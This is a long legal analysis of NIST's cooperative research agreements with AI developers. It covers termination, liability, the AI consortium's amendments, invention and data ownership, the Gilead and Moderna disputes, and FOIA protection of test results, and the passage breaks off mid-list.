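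Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to the people who signed the agreement. If the signatories cannot reach a joint decision, either party may terminate the agreement immediately. The template applies United States law but does not provide for an arbitrator or name a court. Until the dispute is resolved, both sides must continue the work as the director of the NIST laboratory instructs, which gives the government a temporary advantage. This arrangement suits research fairly well, because both sides usually want the project to continue and a court could not make a company's engineers collaborate willingly.

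Termination on 30 days' notice suits testing less well, because a company may want to stop just when the work is going well for the government. If NIST found a serious weakness in a model during the first week of a test, the developer could give notice the same day. It would still owe NIST reasonable efforts for the next 30 days, which is more than it would owe under a non-binding MOU, but after that it could withdraw its model and staff. A serious disagreement about the test could end the agreement even sooner. A CRADA therefore gives NIST firm rights over what it has already learned, but only a weak claim to continued access.

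The clauses on confidential information, inventions, data, licensing and liability survive termination. NIST must therefore keep protecting the developer's confidential information, and each party may keep using the project's data within the limits of the agreement. Borrowed equipment goes back to its owner at the owner's expense. NIST must return or destroy any materials the developer supplied, unless the two agree otherwise. The agreement does not cover inventions that either party conceives after it expires, even if the research continues.

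The collaborator bears most of the liability. It must indemnify the government (cover its losses) if someone brings a claim over the collaborator's use of NIST's research or over products made with it. For example, if a developer built a safety filter on a NIST method and a customer sued over the filter's failure, the developer would bear the cost even if the customer also sued the government. The collaborator also covers claims for harm to its own project staff, except where NIST's gross negligence or wrongful acts caused the harm. NIST does not indemnify the collaborator in return, probably because federal agencies generally may not commit to payments that Congress has not funded. It accepts liability only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for certain injuries, and it does not pay for damage to equipment that the collaborator lends it.

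Some partners cannot accept such terms. State agencies, for example, often lack the legal power to indemnify anyone. The Department of Energy's new order lets its laboratories negotiate the indemnity in these cases, or when the work is non-commercial and the results will be public. NIST's template has a second appendix for exceptions to the standard terms, so a company with a good reason can ask for different ones.

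### New terms for the AI consortium

In an agreement between two parties, either can refuse an amendment or leave, so neither can easily dictate to the other. NIST has a much stronger position in the AI consortium because it has the same agreement with hundreds of organisations. It cannot change a member's terms without that member's signature, but it can offer every member the same amendment and, if the notice clause in its standard template applies, terminate its agreement with any member that refuses. NIST loses very little if a member leaves in protest. More than 600 letters of interest had arrived by January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), so others might well take that member's place.

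NIST first used amendments to change the consortium's direction in March 2025, two months after President Trump took office. Wired reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety" and "responsible AI". The following month, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. Whitford thought this raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the way NIST studies and evaluates powerful AI systems, but added that tension between science and politics was not new at the agency.

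A wider change followed on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of US-developed AI. NIST said it wanted to broaden its support for collaborative research, and that the change would help carry out its own technology strategy and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, spoke of expanding its work on AI measurement by drawing on a broader community. Although the new name does not include the word "safety", some research on dangers continues. One of the six new task groups revives earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another examines false information, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to attack in language models.

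Existing members had to sign the amendment but did not have to reapply. The July 2026 guidance from NIST explains how to correct a misspelt name or an outdated principal investigator in the draft, but it has no procedure for negotiating the substantive terms. Everyone who contributes to the consortium's work, even informally, must be named in the member's agreement. After the main round, changes to the rest of a member's team required another amendment, and new people could not take part until NIST had returned a fully signed copy. NIST expected activities to resume in earnest in August, more than two months after the announcement. The amendment also restricted what members could say publicly about the consortium.

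FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of the administration's continuing move away from safety. It also reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, despite promising that the work would be "open and transparent". The criticism is slightly too strong, since NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* publicly described a meeting in December 2024. But an account of one meeting is a thin record for a group of this size, and without a better one it is hard to tell how much research the new terms displaced.

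Other critics object to the policy behind the amendments. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* noted that the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The same policy required language models sold to federal agencies to be free of "top-down ideological bias", a requirement that Brookings thought sounded like top-down censorship itself. Brookings was discussing the framework and federal purchasing, not the consortium's contract, but a similar worry applies whenever an administration can change the subject of joint research by sending its partners a revised agreement.

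In NIST's defence, a federal agency has to follow lawful policy, and members were free to leave. But some members lose more by leaving than others. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are all members, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, and they have other ways to reach the government if they dislike the terms. A university group that joined to study responsible AI has fewer. It can either work on an agenda it did not apply for or give up its part in drafting the tests with NIST and the companies.

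## Dividing inventions, software and data

Who owns an invention under a CRADA depends mainly on who thought of it. Section 3710a(b) of the U.S. Code has one set of rules for inventions that a laboratory employee helped make and another for those that the collaborator's staff made alone. Funding does not affect ownership, so a company could pay for all of NIST's work on a project and still not own what NIST's scientists invented, although it would have the first chance to license it.

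NIST's 2018 template covers an invention only if someone conceived it under the agreement. An invention that either party conceived elsewhere is a "background invention", and the agreement conveys no rights in it. A developer that arrives with a patented filter for dangerous requests therefore keeps full control of the filter, even if the two sides spend a year testing it. The government's older inventions are slightly more accessible. Since 2000, a laboratory has been able to license one to its collaborator if a patent application was on file before the parties signed and the invention falls directly within the scope of the work. Without such a license, a company might gain rights in a new invention but be unable to use it because doing so would infringe the patent on an older one.

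### Who owns an invention

If NIST's staff make an invention alone, NIST owns it. The statute lets a laboratory license such an invention to the collaborator or transfer the patent outright, and the laboratory can promise to do either before the work begins. In each case the government keeps a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. This government-use licence covers use "by or on behalf of the Government", which includes use by contractors. If a developer took an exclusive licence on a filter that NIST had invented, the Department of Defense could still hire a rival developer to build the filter into a military system. The rival could not sell the filter to a bank, however. It would also have to write its own code, because a patent licence covers the invention and not the first developer's software.

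If the company's staff make the invention alone, the laboratory must ensure that the company can keep title. In exchange, the company "normally" grants the government a licence for research or other government purposes. "Normally" allows exceptions, but NIST's standard text includes none. The government does not receive a share of the company's royalties or have a say in whom the company licenses.

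The government-use licence costs a company most when the government is its main customer. In 2000, Congress addressed this problem for the nuclear weapons laboratories by letting an official waive the licence when keeping it would "substantially inhibit" the sale of an invention that served an important national security mission. That power expired after five years, and Congress never gave it to NIST.

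When staff from both sides conceive an invention together, the template makes the parties joint owners. The statute treats a joint invention like one of the laboratory's own, so the collaborator has its option on a licence. Each joint owner of a US patent can generally use the invention, and license its own interest, without asking the other. A developer may therefore want an exclusive licence even though it is already a joint owner, because if it let its option lapse, NIST could license its own interest to a competitor.

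If a laboratory has given a collaborator title to an invention or an exclusive licence to it, the government can require the collaborator to license the invention to another company, but only in "exceptional circumstances". The government must also find that the collaborator is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need, is not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations, or has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. The collaborator must then offer a licence on reasonable terms to a "responsible applicant". If it refuses, the government can grant the licence itself. The collaborator can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

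The text doesn't limit the health-and-safety ground to medicines, though Congress seems to have had them in mind. If a developer held exclusive rights in the best way to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, and refused to share it, the government would have a reasonable argument for using the power. But the power doesn't cover inventions that a collaborator's employees made alone, so whether the public has any recourse could depend on whether a NIST scientist contributed to the idea.

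### The option and its timetable

The collaborator's option on an exclusive licence covers only the agreed field of use, which NIST's template defines by the subject matter of the research plan, so a company that wants exclusive rights for more uses needs a broader plan. For example, if the plan is to test language models for dangerous cyberattack skills, the exclusive licence would cover only that purpose, and NIST could license the same invention to a maker of medical software.

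In practice, the option gives the collaborator a right to negotiate first, since it leaves the license's territory, markets, length and royalties to be agreed later. If the talks fail, NIST may license its interest to others. The template requires terms in line with those customary in the field for inventions of similar promise, and royalties should reflect what each side contributed. These standards are sensible for a field such as drugs, where companies have licensed inventions for decades, but there is much less custom to go by in AI testing.

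The template has several deadlines. Suppose that a NIST scientist and a developer's engineer jointly invent a safeguard, that the parties exchange written disclosures of it on 1 March 2027, and that each step then takes as long as the template allows:

| Date | Step | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Written disclosure of the joint invention | 0 |
| 1 September 2027 | Developer's six months to file a US patent application end; it gives notice and files a full application | 6 |
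| 1 December 2027 | Last day for the developer to take up the option in writing | 9 |
| 1 June 2028 | Six months of licence negotiations end | 15 |
| 1 September 2028 | End of a three-month extension, if both sides agree to one | 18 |

If the developer misses the September 2027 deadline, NIST may file instead. Whoever files pays for the application and controls it. The three months for taking up the option begin when one party notifies the other that it intends to file a non-provisional application, rather than at disclosure. A non-provisional application is the full kind that the patent office examines. Inventors often file a provisional application first, which is cheaper and lets them keep its filing date if they file the full application within a year. The template doesn't make clear whether a provisional application would meet the six-month deadline. If it would, the developer could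 file one in September 2027 and give notice of the full application a year later, and the negotiations could run until September 2029, two and a half years after the disclosure.

For an invention by NIST's staff alone, the three months begin when the government gives notice that it intends to file. The government may never give that notice, because the template does not require an owner to seek a patent. The option covers only patents and patent applications, so NIST could publish a new test method without patenting it and leave the developer with nothing to license. The developer might argue that the statute's option on "any such invention" includes unpatented ones, but an exclusive licence is of little use without a patent to enforce. A developer that wants exclusive rights should ask NIST to commit to filing.

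A company with an exclusive licence can sue infringers in its own right, but few of NIST's collaborators seem to obtain one. According to NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office FY25 Snapshot*, the agency signed 234 new CRADAs in fiscal 2025 and apparently granted just one exclusive licence, compared with 11 research licences linked to CRADAs. Some of that year's agreements may still lead to exclusive licences, since the negotiations take so long, but most collaborators probably want something else from NIST.

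NIST does not appear to have published a newer general template. Its policy summary, updated in September 2025, describes the same arrangement but is stricter than the statute about manufacturing. NIST requires companies to make commercial products from the joint inventions substantially in the United States, whereas the statute only requires laboratory directors to give preference to businesses that agree to do so. The main text of the 2018 template has no manufacturing clause, so the requirement would have to be in an added term or the eventual licence.

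The statutory wording covers products that embody an invention and products "produced through the use of" one. A language model could fall into the second group if a developer trained it with a method that came out of the joint work. Suppose the developer then trained the next version in a data centre abroad. If training counts as manufacturing, the developer would have broken its promise and given the government grounds to license the invention to its rivals. If manufacturing means writing the code, the developer might have done nothing wrong. The statute doesn't define manufacturing for software, so a careful developer would settle the meaning in the licence.

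### Copyright and the shared data

A patent protects a way of doing something, while copyright protects the particular words or code that someone wrote. Copyright arises automatically, but section 105 of Title 17 denies it in the United States to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs. Anyone in the country who lawfully obtains a program that NIST staff wrote may copy it, change it and sell the result. NIST may still own copyright in other countries, so a British company could need permission for something an American company may do freely.

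The collaborator can hold copyright in publications that its own staff wrote alone, and in the parts of a joint publication that are identifiably theirs. It must acknowledge NIST's contribution and let the government copy, adapt and distribute the material for government purposes. The template treats data and software that the two sides wrote together as having no US copyright. This is a debatable reading of section 105, which concerns works of the government and does not clearly cover a work with a private co-author. A company that signs the template accepts NIST's reading, at least in its dealings with NIST. If its engineers want to keep copyright in their code, they should write separate files instead of editing NIST's.

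Copyright matters less between the parties because they agree to exchange all CRADA data, meaning the recorded information and software first produced in the joint work. Each may use the data for its own purposes without paying the other or asking permission, as long as it meets its other obligations under the agreement, including those on confidential information.

The AI consortium's rule is much simpler. Like the cybersecurity centre's template, the agreement that its members signed from 2023 dedicates inventions from the joint work to the public domain, so nobody needs an option or a timetable. That suits a shared way of measuring AI systems, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. But a member with a commercially valuable idea has a good reason to develop it outside the consortium, because competitors could freely use any invention made within it. Outsiders cannot check whether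 the clause changed when NIST amended the agreement in 2026, because NIST now gives the consortium template only to qualifying applicants.

### Gilead and the HIV-prevention patents

A long dispute over HIV drugs shows what can go wrong when a government laboratory and a company work together without a CRADA. In 2004, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, wanted to know whether drugs that treat HIV could also prevent infection. Gilead Sciences had spent more than a billion dollars developing two such drugs and Truvada, the pill that combined them. It was reluctant to run prevention trials itself but willing to give the CDC the drugs for free.

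*Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. United States* (Lettow, 2022), an opinion on Gilead's contract claims, describes how the company and the CDC negotiated their agreements. They discussed a CRADA, but both preferred material transfer agreements for the studies in monkeys. Gilead asked for the first right to negotiate an exclusive licence to anything the CDC invented with the drugs. The CDC replied that the government could not grant rights in advance under a material transfer agreement. As a compromise, the CDC agreed to notify Gilead promptly of any inventions and give "serious and reasonable consideration" to a licence request. For two trials in people, Gilead first proposed to own every invention directly related to the drug under study. The CDC said it could not grant that either. They signed clinical trial agreements in which the CDC promised to put the results in the public domain and not to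 patent inventions derived from the use of the drugs in the trials.

The CDC filed a provisional patent application in February 2006, based on the monkey studies, and did not tell Gilead. Two CDC offices each thought the other was responsible for giving notice, and a CDC official testified that the duty belonged to the scientist in charge. He testified that notifying suppliers of materials was "not something I do". The CDC then urged Gilead to seek approval for Truvada as a preventive drug, still without mentioning the application, and the Food and Drug Administration approved that use in 2012. Gilead received effective notice only in October 2014, in a standard email asking whether it wanted to license the technology.

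The first patent issued in June 2015. According to Fierce Pharma's *Gilead settles with US government in long-running patent dust-up over PrEP meds*, the government then offered Gilead a licence in return for a royalty, and the company refused. In 2019 the government sued Gilead in Delaware for infringement, seeking more than a billion dollars. Gilead sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims in 2020 for breach of the material transfer and clinical trial agreements.

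The government argued that it had given notice through a dozen scientific articles, some brochures and the CVs that CDC scientists had sent to Gilead when they applied for jobs there. Lettow rejected this argument. He held that sharing results and giving notice of an invention were separate duties, and that a vague line about a patent application in an article's statement of competing interests fulfilled only the first. He also pointed out that Gilead could not ask for a licence on an invention it did not know about. He ruled that the CDC had broken the material transfer agreements because eight years was not prompt. He did not yet rule on the clinical trial agreements because the record did not show whether the patents drew on the trials.

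A ruling unsealed in January 2024 went against the government on those agreements too. According to *CDC Patent Apps Lead Gilead To Victory In HIV Research Feud* (Kass, 2024), the decisive point was that the CDC had repeatedly cited the research in its patent applications. The government had already lost the patent case in May 2023, when a Delaware jury found its patents invalid. By May 2024 the contract case had moved on to damages, and the court ordered Gilead to hand over its lawyers' unredacted bills (*Gilead Ordered to Show Attorney Bills in HIV Studies Breach Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2024).

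The parties settled the whole dispute in January 2025. The government withdrew its appeal, and Gilead (2025) announced that it would receive a licence to certain current and future government patents on HIV prevention. The settlement referred to a new agreement, a "materials CRADA", whose text the government did not release. PrEP4All, a group that campaigns for wider access to HIV prevention, had to sue twice under the Freedom of Information Act, first for the settlement and then for the CRADA. Its requests began in February 2025 (Gay City News, *PrEP4All sues federal government over 2025 HIV prevention research agreement*).

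The text that PrEP4All (2026) eventually published differs greatly from NIST's template. If NIH or the CDC acquires rights in an invention by using Gilead's materials under the agreement, Gilead automatically receives a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence. The licence is not exclusive, so the agencies can license other companies too, but Gilead doesn't have to negotiate for it or meet a deadline. For the monkey studies in 2004, Gilead had asked only for the first chance at a paid licence.

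PrEP4All argued that the government had given up its remaining leverage for little in return, after at least $143 million of publicly funded research. Its complaint about secrecy is fair, since neither department involved explained the settlement. Its complaint about leverage is weaker, because the government was not in a strong position when it settled. A jury had already found the patents invalid, and the government had lost twice on the contracts and faced a claim for damages, though a successful appeal might have changed that.

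A CRADA for the monkey studies would have given Gilead the option it wanted, because the statute requires one, but it might not have prevented the CDC's failure to give notice. NIST's template requires each party to disclose inventions promptly and to send the other copies of its provisional patent applications. The CDC had also promised prompt notice, but it had made nobody responsible for giving it. Each party to a testing agreement should name a person to notify the other of inventions.

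### Moderna and the vaccine sequence

The dispute between NIH and Moderna was about who the inventors were, which comes before the question of how to divide rights. NIH scientists had worked with the company for about four years on vaccines for other diseases when they turned to COVID-19 in January 2020. FDAnews' *Moderna in Talks With NIH Over COVID-19 Vaccine Patent Dispute* (2021) called the arrangement a partnership and a collaboration without naming its legal form, so it may not have been a CRADA. The form would not have decided this dispute, because a contract can settle what follows from joint inventorship, but patent law determines who the inventors are.

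Moderna stated in a July 2021 patent filing that it had considered whether three NIH scientists, Kizzmekia Corbett, Barney Graham and John Mascola, helped invent the vaccine's messenger RNA, and had concluded in good faith that they did not. FDAnews' *Moderna and NIH Dig in Over COVID-19 Vaccine Patent Dispute* reported that NIH did its own review and disagreed. Moderna said that its staff alone had selected the sequence, using the company's technology, and that the NIH scientists did not know the sequence until after the company had filed for a patent. NIH's director, Francis Collins, called this a major mistake.

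The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggested. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Graham described NIH as doing the first and last parts of the project, with Moderna in the middle. NIH worked on the design of the spike protein and on the clinical trials, while Moderna handled manufacturing. Someone can be essential to a project without conceiving the particular thing that a patent claims. Moderna named federal scientists as co-inventors on an application for a method of using the vaccine, but left them off three applications that covered the sequence. Neither side's public statements settle the hard question of whether choosing the protein's design amounted to helping invent the RNA that encodes it.

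The answer mattered financially because a co-owner could have licensed the patent to other manufacturers, and Moderna expected sales of $15 billion to $18 billion in 2021, according to BioPharma Dive. In September 2021, Moderna offered to make the government a co-owner of the disputed applications, while still denying that government scientists were co-inventors. The offer would have given NIH most of the practical benefit without credit for the invention, and it did not end the disagreement.

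In December 2021 the patent office was ready to grant the patent on the sequence, but Moderna declined it and filed a continuation, a follow-on application that could still lead to some or all of the same claims. This postponed the question of inventorship. Moderna said in its *Statement on Intellectual Property* (2021) that the move would allow more time for talks, and acknowledged that NIH felt "equally strongly" about its scientists' role. Bloomberg took the filing to mean that there would be no court fight for the time being.

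### What AI testing produces

NIST and its collaborators wrote most of their agreements for physical inventions and ordinary software. AI testing produces some things that fit the rules in those agreements well and others that fit badly. The rules of section 3710a apply only if the parties signed a CRADA. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, so the answers below don't necessarily apply to them.

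**Test questions** are data, and copyright is the main form of ownership. Questions that NIST staff write have no US copyright. A developer can hold copyright in questions it writes, although very short ones may not qualify. The rule on exchanging data causes a more serious problem. If NIST writes 500 questions during the project, they are CRADA data, so NIST must share them with the developer. The developer may then use them for its own purposes, including training its next model, which would make that model's score on the same questions nearly worthless. NIST can avoid this by writing the questions before the agreement starts or under a different project, because the duty to share covers only data "first produced" in the joint work. It could also add an exception in the appendix. A developer might reasonably object if it couldn't then check the questions' quality.

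**Attack prompts**, the wordings that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are also CRADA data when testers first write them in the joint work. Many are too short or too functional for copyright to offer much protection. A general technique for producing them might qualify as an invention, and its owner could then in theory use a patent to stop others from selling tools based on it. But a patent application normally becomes public, and neither party is likely to want that while the technique still works, so for attack prompts the rules on secrecy will usually matter more than ownership.

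**Evaluation software** can fall under both sets of rules, because copyright covers the code and a patent may cover the method behind it. If NIST staff write a program that runs the tests and a developer's engineers write a separate module that scores the answers, the developer can hold copyright in its module, while anyone in the United States who lawfully has a copy of NIST's part may reuse it. If they write the whole program together, the template treats all of it as free of US copyright. Patent protection is uncertain because US courts have refused patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer, and a formula for scoring answers is close to that.

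The institute's CRADA with OpenMined could raise a different problem, over open-source licensing. NIST describes OpenMined as a developer of open-source software that lets organisations compute on data without giving it to one another. Open-source licences mostly rely on copyright, so a licence that required users to publish their improvements would be difficult to enforce in the United States against someone who took only the parts that NIST employees had written. This may not trouble OpenMined, since the code would be open either way, but a collaborator that depends on such a condition should record who wrote each file.

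**A new safeguard** is the product most likely to be worth a patent and to cause a dispute. Suppose a NIST scientist finds that a model gives dangerous answers when a user spreads a request over several messages, and a developer's engineer then designs a filter that reads the whole conversation. Discovering a problem does not usually make someone an inventor of the solution, so the filter would probably belong to the developer alone, and NIST would have only the government-use licence. If the scientist had suggested reading the whole conversation, the scientist and engineer might be joint inventors. NIST would then co-own the filter and could license it to other developers if the first developer did not take up its option. Two people who talk every day may honestly remember differently who suggested an idea, as NIH and Moderna perhaps did, so dated notes are worth keeping.

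The developer's engineers will probably have worked on safeguards before the agreement and will continue after it. The template covers inventions conceived "under this CRADA", and it isn't obvious whether that includes an idea an engineer has while working on her own after reading test results. The developer would prefer to call it a background invention and owe the government nothing. NIST could reply that the idea came directly from the joint work. The parties could agree on a list of existing safeguards and current projects before testing begins, which would settle some of these cases but not all.

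**Model outputs** fit the rules worst. A model's answers during a test are recorded information first produced in the joint work, so they are CRADA data and each side may use them. But US copyright law requires a human author, so an answer the model composed by itself probably has no copyright. A developer's employee who heavily edits or arranges the answers might have a copyright claim to the edited part, but a federal employee's contribution gets no US copyright.

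The developer could argue that the outputs are its own proprietary information. The template's definition of that term covers data that the collaborator creates "solely" at its own research facilities, and the model may run on the developer's servers while NIST staff send prompts from Maryland. The argument looks weak because NIST staff chose the prompts, but the template, which dates from 2018, does not address this situation. Developers' ordinary terms of service also commonly forbid customers to train competing models on outputs. A signed CRADA replaces any earlier understanding on the same subject, so NIST could probably train a detector of harmful answers on the test results unless the CRADA prohibited it.

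A model may also propose the invention. If a NIST scientist asks the developer's model how to block an attack and it suggests a new kind of filter, it is unclear how the template's rules apply, because they assign an invention to the party whose employees conceived it, and US patents require a human inventor. The scientist might qualify if she substantially shaped the idea. If she only asked the question and recognised a good answer, there may be no inventor and no patent. The developer would not own the invention merely because it owned the model. Both sides could still use the written suggestion as CRADA data, and anyone else who lawfully obtained it could use it too. A developer that expects its models to do much of the research should therefore not count on the option for protection.

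## Keeping the company's information secret

Both sides of a CRADA may use the project's data, but anyone else, including a rival developer, can file a FOIA request for it without giving a reason. Congress dealt with this problem in 1989 by adding section 3710a(c)(7), which protects information differently depending on who produced it.

### Who produced the information

The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from a collaborator through the work. The bar has no time limit. If a developer gives NIST a document that explains how it trained an unreleased model, NIST must still protect the document decades later if the method is still secret. The bar does not cover a brochure that the developer provides with the document, because the information in the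 brochure is not confidential.

NIST's own measurements did not come from the developer, so the mandatory rule does not cover them. The director may instead withhold them for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had the collaborator supplied them. Such results are usually called protected CRADA information. The five years start when the laboratory produces a result, not when the project ends or when somebody asks for the records. The company has no statutory right to this protection, and the provision does not stop the laboratory from publishing.

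In 2021 Congress allowed a longer term of secrecy, up to 30 years in total. The agency must first find that the information could reasonably need the extra time "to reach commercialization". The text mentions nuclear technology only as an example, so other fields can qualify. But the longer term would be hard to justify for AI test results, because AI products reach the market much faster than reactor designs, which may well take decades, and a list of a model's weaknesses is not something a company would bring to market.

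The statute has no separate rule for what the company produces during the project. If the company's staff obtain results alone and give them to NIST, the results get the same permanent protection as the secrets the company brought with it, because NIST received them from the collaborator. NIST takes the same approach in its template. If the company never hands the results over, NIST normally has no record to release, though the duty to exchange CRADA data limits how much the company can withhold.

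### The nautical charts

Results that both sides worked on are harder to classify. The main ruling on them came from a dispute over nautical charts. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, wanted a partner to help turn its paper charts into an electronic system. Several firms, including DeLorme, were interested, but NOAA chose BSB Electronic Charts and signed a CRADA with it in August 1994. NOAA had scanned 202 charts before the signing, and it scanned another 21 afterward, working alongside BSB's staff. That November DeLorme requested all the scans under FOIA, and it sued when NOAA refused.

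In *DeLorme Publishing Co. v. National Oceanic & Atmospheric Administration* (1996), federal judge Hornby allowed NOAA to withhold all the files, each for five years after it was developed. DeLorme had argued that feeding film into a scanner was not research, but Hornby thought this too narrow because the scanning was one step in developing a new product. He also protected the 202 files NOAA had made before any agreement existed, because it had made them in anticipation of one.

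NOAA asked for more than this on the other 21 files, claiming they were permanently secret because it had "obtained" them from BSB. Hornby rejected the claim because the presence of BSB's staff during the scanning did not make the scans BSB's information. Joint results therefore get at most five years of secrecy, except for any part the company can show it supplied.

NIST need not share test questions with the developer if it wrote them before signing a CRADA. The *DeLorme* ruling on the earlier files suggests that NIST could also keep those questions from the public for five years if it wrote them with that CRADA in mind. Questions from an unrelated project probably would not qualify.

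*DeLorme* is a trial court decision, and the parties agreed to drop the appeal. It rests partly on a definition of confidentiality that the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. Companies can generally meet the new definition more easily, so NOAA would probably win again, but another court would not have to follow *DeLorme* on files that predate the agreement.

Congress made the five-year rule to encourage companies to sign CRADAs. A 1989 conference report, which Hornby quoted, called the threat of disclosure under FOIA the biggest reason companies had given for declining them.

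### How FOIA treats the records

Under FOIA, an agency may withhold a passage only if one of the act's nine exemptions covers it. For CRADA records, the main ones are Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information.

A statute qualifies under Exemption 3 if it leaves the agency no discretion, or if it sets particular criteria for withholding or refers to particular types of matter. The bar on disclosing a collaborator's secrets leaves no discretion, and the five-year power sets criteria. DeLorme did not contest the point, but the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2024) lists section 3710a(c), citing Hornby's decision and a 2002 case against NIH. The 30-year term is less secure because a secrecy statute enacted since 2009 must expressly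 cite Exemption 3 to qualify, and the 2021 amendment does not. A requester who wanted results from the sixth year onwards could reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover them.

Exemption 4 applies with or without a CRADA. The Department of Justice explains in its FOIA guide that the leading definition of a trade secret covers only information directly connected to making a product. One court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product, not how it was made. On that reasoning, a developer's training method could be a trade secret, but the model's score on a safety test could not.

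Most business information must therefore qualify under the exemption's broader category, which covers commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person" and that is privileged or confidential. "Person" includes companies but not federal agencies. For decades, an agency usually had to show that disclosure would make such information harder to obtain in the future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the need to prove competitive harm and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

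The court left open whether the assurance is essential. Some judges treat the lack of an assurance as one factor among several, while others have assumed that one is required. An assurance can be implied, but the claim can fail if the government has given notice that the agency may publish the information. A developer should get the assurance in writing before it hands anything over.

Since 2016, an agency that withholds information under an exemption has generally also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. Federal courts in Washington and New York look for harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the old test, but a court in northern California held that the loss of the information's privacy is enough. The requirement does not apply to material that Exemption 3 protects (FOIA Wiki, *Foreseeable Harm Standard*). A CRADA therefore lets the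 agency avoid having to show harm, which it might fail to do under Exemption 4.

FOIA's exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, removes much of that choice for business information. It forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, finances and similar matters unless the law authorises them to. If Exemption 4 covers a document, the act has generally required the agency to withhold it. If it doesn't, FOIA itself authorises the release, so the act does not prevent it. The exemption and the act may no longer cover exactly the same information, because *Argus Leader* broadened Exemption 4 but did not change the criminal law.

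Agencies cited the CRADA provision only 12 times in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. NASA cited it five times and the Department of Veterans Affairs four times. The Department of Commerce did not cite it, though it cited a secrecy statute for the semiconductor industry 28 times. Perhaps few people request CRADA records, or agencies are more familiar with Exemption 4. NIST relied on Exemption 4 in a well-documented dispute over one of its CRADAs.

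### Three sentences in the Ligado agreement

In 2016 NIST signed a CRADA with Ligado Networks, a telecommunications company, to measure how signals from mobile networks affect GPS receivers. David Besson requested a copy in May 2018. NIST released the agreement but removed the names of Ligado's staff, the statement of work, and the details of the money and equipment Ligado contributed. Besson sued without a lawyer.

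In the court's first full opinion in *Besson v. United States Department of Commerce* (2020), reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Amit Mehta let NIST withhold Ligado's contributions because a competitor could learn from them how the company had designed its network and what that had cost. He accepted that Ligado had supplied the details under an implied assurance of secrecy, since NIST knew that its private partners wanted to protect such information.

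The court did not, however, protect the names of Ligado's employees. Ligado argued that rivals could use them to deduce its strategy or try to recruit its engineers, but it had not shown that it kept its employees' identities secret or that any of them had skills so unusual that a name would reveal the company's plans. NIST's template classifies the collaborator's project team as proprietary business information, but this ruling shows that a court need not accept that label.

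The court sent the statement of work back to NIST because Ligado had admitted, in one sentence of its declaration, that "certain limited aspects" of it might be available in public documents. NIST then released the public parts and withheld three sentences. Mehta (2021), in *Besson v. United States Department of Commerce*, upheld that decision three years after the original request. Besson had listed many of Ligado's public statements, but he could not show that any of them duplicated the withheld sentences.

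Besson also pointed to two clauses in the CRADA. In one, the parties had promised not to give each other any proprietary information, so he argued that the statement of work could not be confidential. Mehta replied that Exemption 4 protects more than what the agreement called "proprietary" information. The other clause exempted "Protected Results" from FOIA, and Mehta held that it did not remove protection from everything else.

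NIST's 2018 template has no clause on protected results. It protects what the company supplies or produces alone, but it does not commit the laboratory's director to use the power to keep NIST's own findings confidential for up to five years. A developer that signs the standard text is relying on the director's goodwill to protect the results it probably worries about most. It should ask for a clause on protected results in the appendix for exceptions.

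### The duties in NIST's template

The company must put a proprietary-information notice on every confidential item it delivers. The template does not specify the consequence of omitting the notice. An unmarked document could still meet the definition of proprietary information, and the statute does not require marking. But an officer handling a FOIA request years later may not realise the document is sensitive. Marking is also evidence of confidentiality under Exemption 4, because courts consider whether a company labels its documents, restricts access to them and requires confidentiality agreements. Much of what NIST learns in an AI test will come from conversations and from using the model, so the developer should confirm that information in writing and put a notice on the testers' login page.

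NIST agrees to use the information only for the research plan and to make its "best efforts" to keep it confidential. This promise is stronger than the "reasonable efforts" both sides owe on the research, but it is not a guarantee, and the template sets no compensation for a leak. If someone requests the company's information, NIST must promptly tell the company, which can then argue against release. NIST makes the decision, and it accepts no liability if it concludes, after consulting the company, that it cannot lawfully withhold the material. A company that disagrees can ask a court to block the release through a reverse FOIA suit.

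The template excludes six kinds of information from protection:

- information that NIST already had;
- information that becomes public through no fault of NIST;
- information that NIST receives from someone else who owes no duty of confidentiality;
- information that the company gives to an outsider without requiring secrecy;
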